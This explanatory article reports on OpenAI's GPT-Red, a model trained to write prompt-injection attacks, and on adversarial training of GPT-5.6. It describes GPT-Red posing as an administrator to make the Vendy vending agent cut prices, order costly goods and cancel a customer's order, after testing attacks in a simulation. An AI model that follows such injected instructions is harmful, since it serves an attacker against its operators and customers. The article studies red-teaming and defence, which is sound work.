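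GPT-Red seems to have developed the idea much further than people had. Its versions succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, while the human versions worked in 4.3% of attempts across all models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's is for attacks typed to the model, whereas people were planting text for agents to read. Still, the case suggests a division of labour that reverses the one in Go, where a program found the weakness and Pelrine turned it into a plan that a person could carry out. Here people found the idea first, and a program made it far more effective.

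### The vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent in regular use that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy, built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tracked stock, set prices, ordered products and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to make Vendy order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. In the attack on prices, it posed as a trusted administrator.

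An office worker could have thought of the same disguise. GPT-Red's main advantage was preparation. It had a description of the system and a close simulation of the real agent, so it could test many messages and see which actions each one caused. A customer at the machine would have to experiment in public, where staff might notice. This is only one machine in one office, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live agent.

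### GPT-5.6 and the old attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to make its own models harder to hijack. Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also replayed the human attacks recorded in the contest, and GPT-5.6 resisted all except one that the automatic grader had wrongly marked as a success.

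The second result is weaker than it sounds because people had written those attacks for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Nasr and colleagues found that defences which stopped nearly all old attacks often failed against new ones, just as KataGo's repaired networks had failed against new attacks.

The result against GPT-Red is more informative because GPT-Red could write new attacks for GPT-5.6 and test them before choosing one. But GPT-Red had finished learning before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. In Go, defenders also did well against attackers that had stopped training. A harder test would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target. OpenAI plans to alternate between training stronger attackers and stronger defenders, so it may eventually publish the results of such a test.

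More attacks succeeded in some of OpenAI's other tests. The company trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also excluded some kinds of task from training entirely, including agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs programs on its own. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case. Its protection was therefore incomplete, although these attacks were unusually strong and the material was unfamiliar.

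Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the remaining rate for the stronger injections at about 3.8% and notes that many would succeed in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts, though the results for Opus suggest that some tasks would take many more attempts than others. OpenAI ran the tests without its products' additional safeguards, so a real attacker would face more defenses.

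OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 gained this resistance without losing ordinary ability or refusing more requests unnecessarily. By contrast, KataGo's most heavily defended relative had become weaker at ordinary Go. If OpenAI's finding holds up, language models may be able to devote far more of their training to defence than Go programs could.

The recorded attacks cannot show how well skilled people would do against GPT-5.6 if they could study it. Finding out would require a new contest. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold one every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. They also want to test each model with and without extended reasoning, and to run each attack more than once so that a lucky success counts for less.
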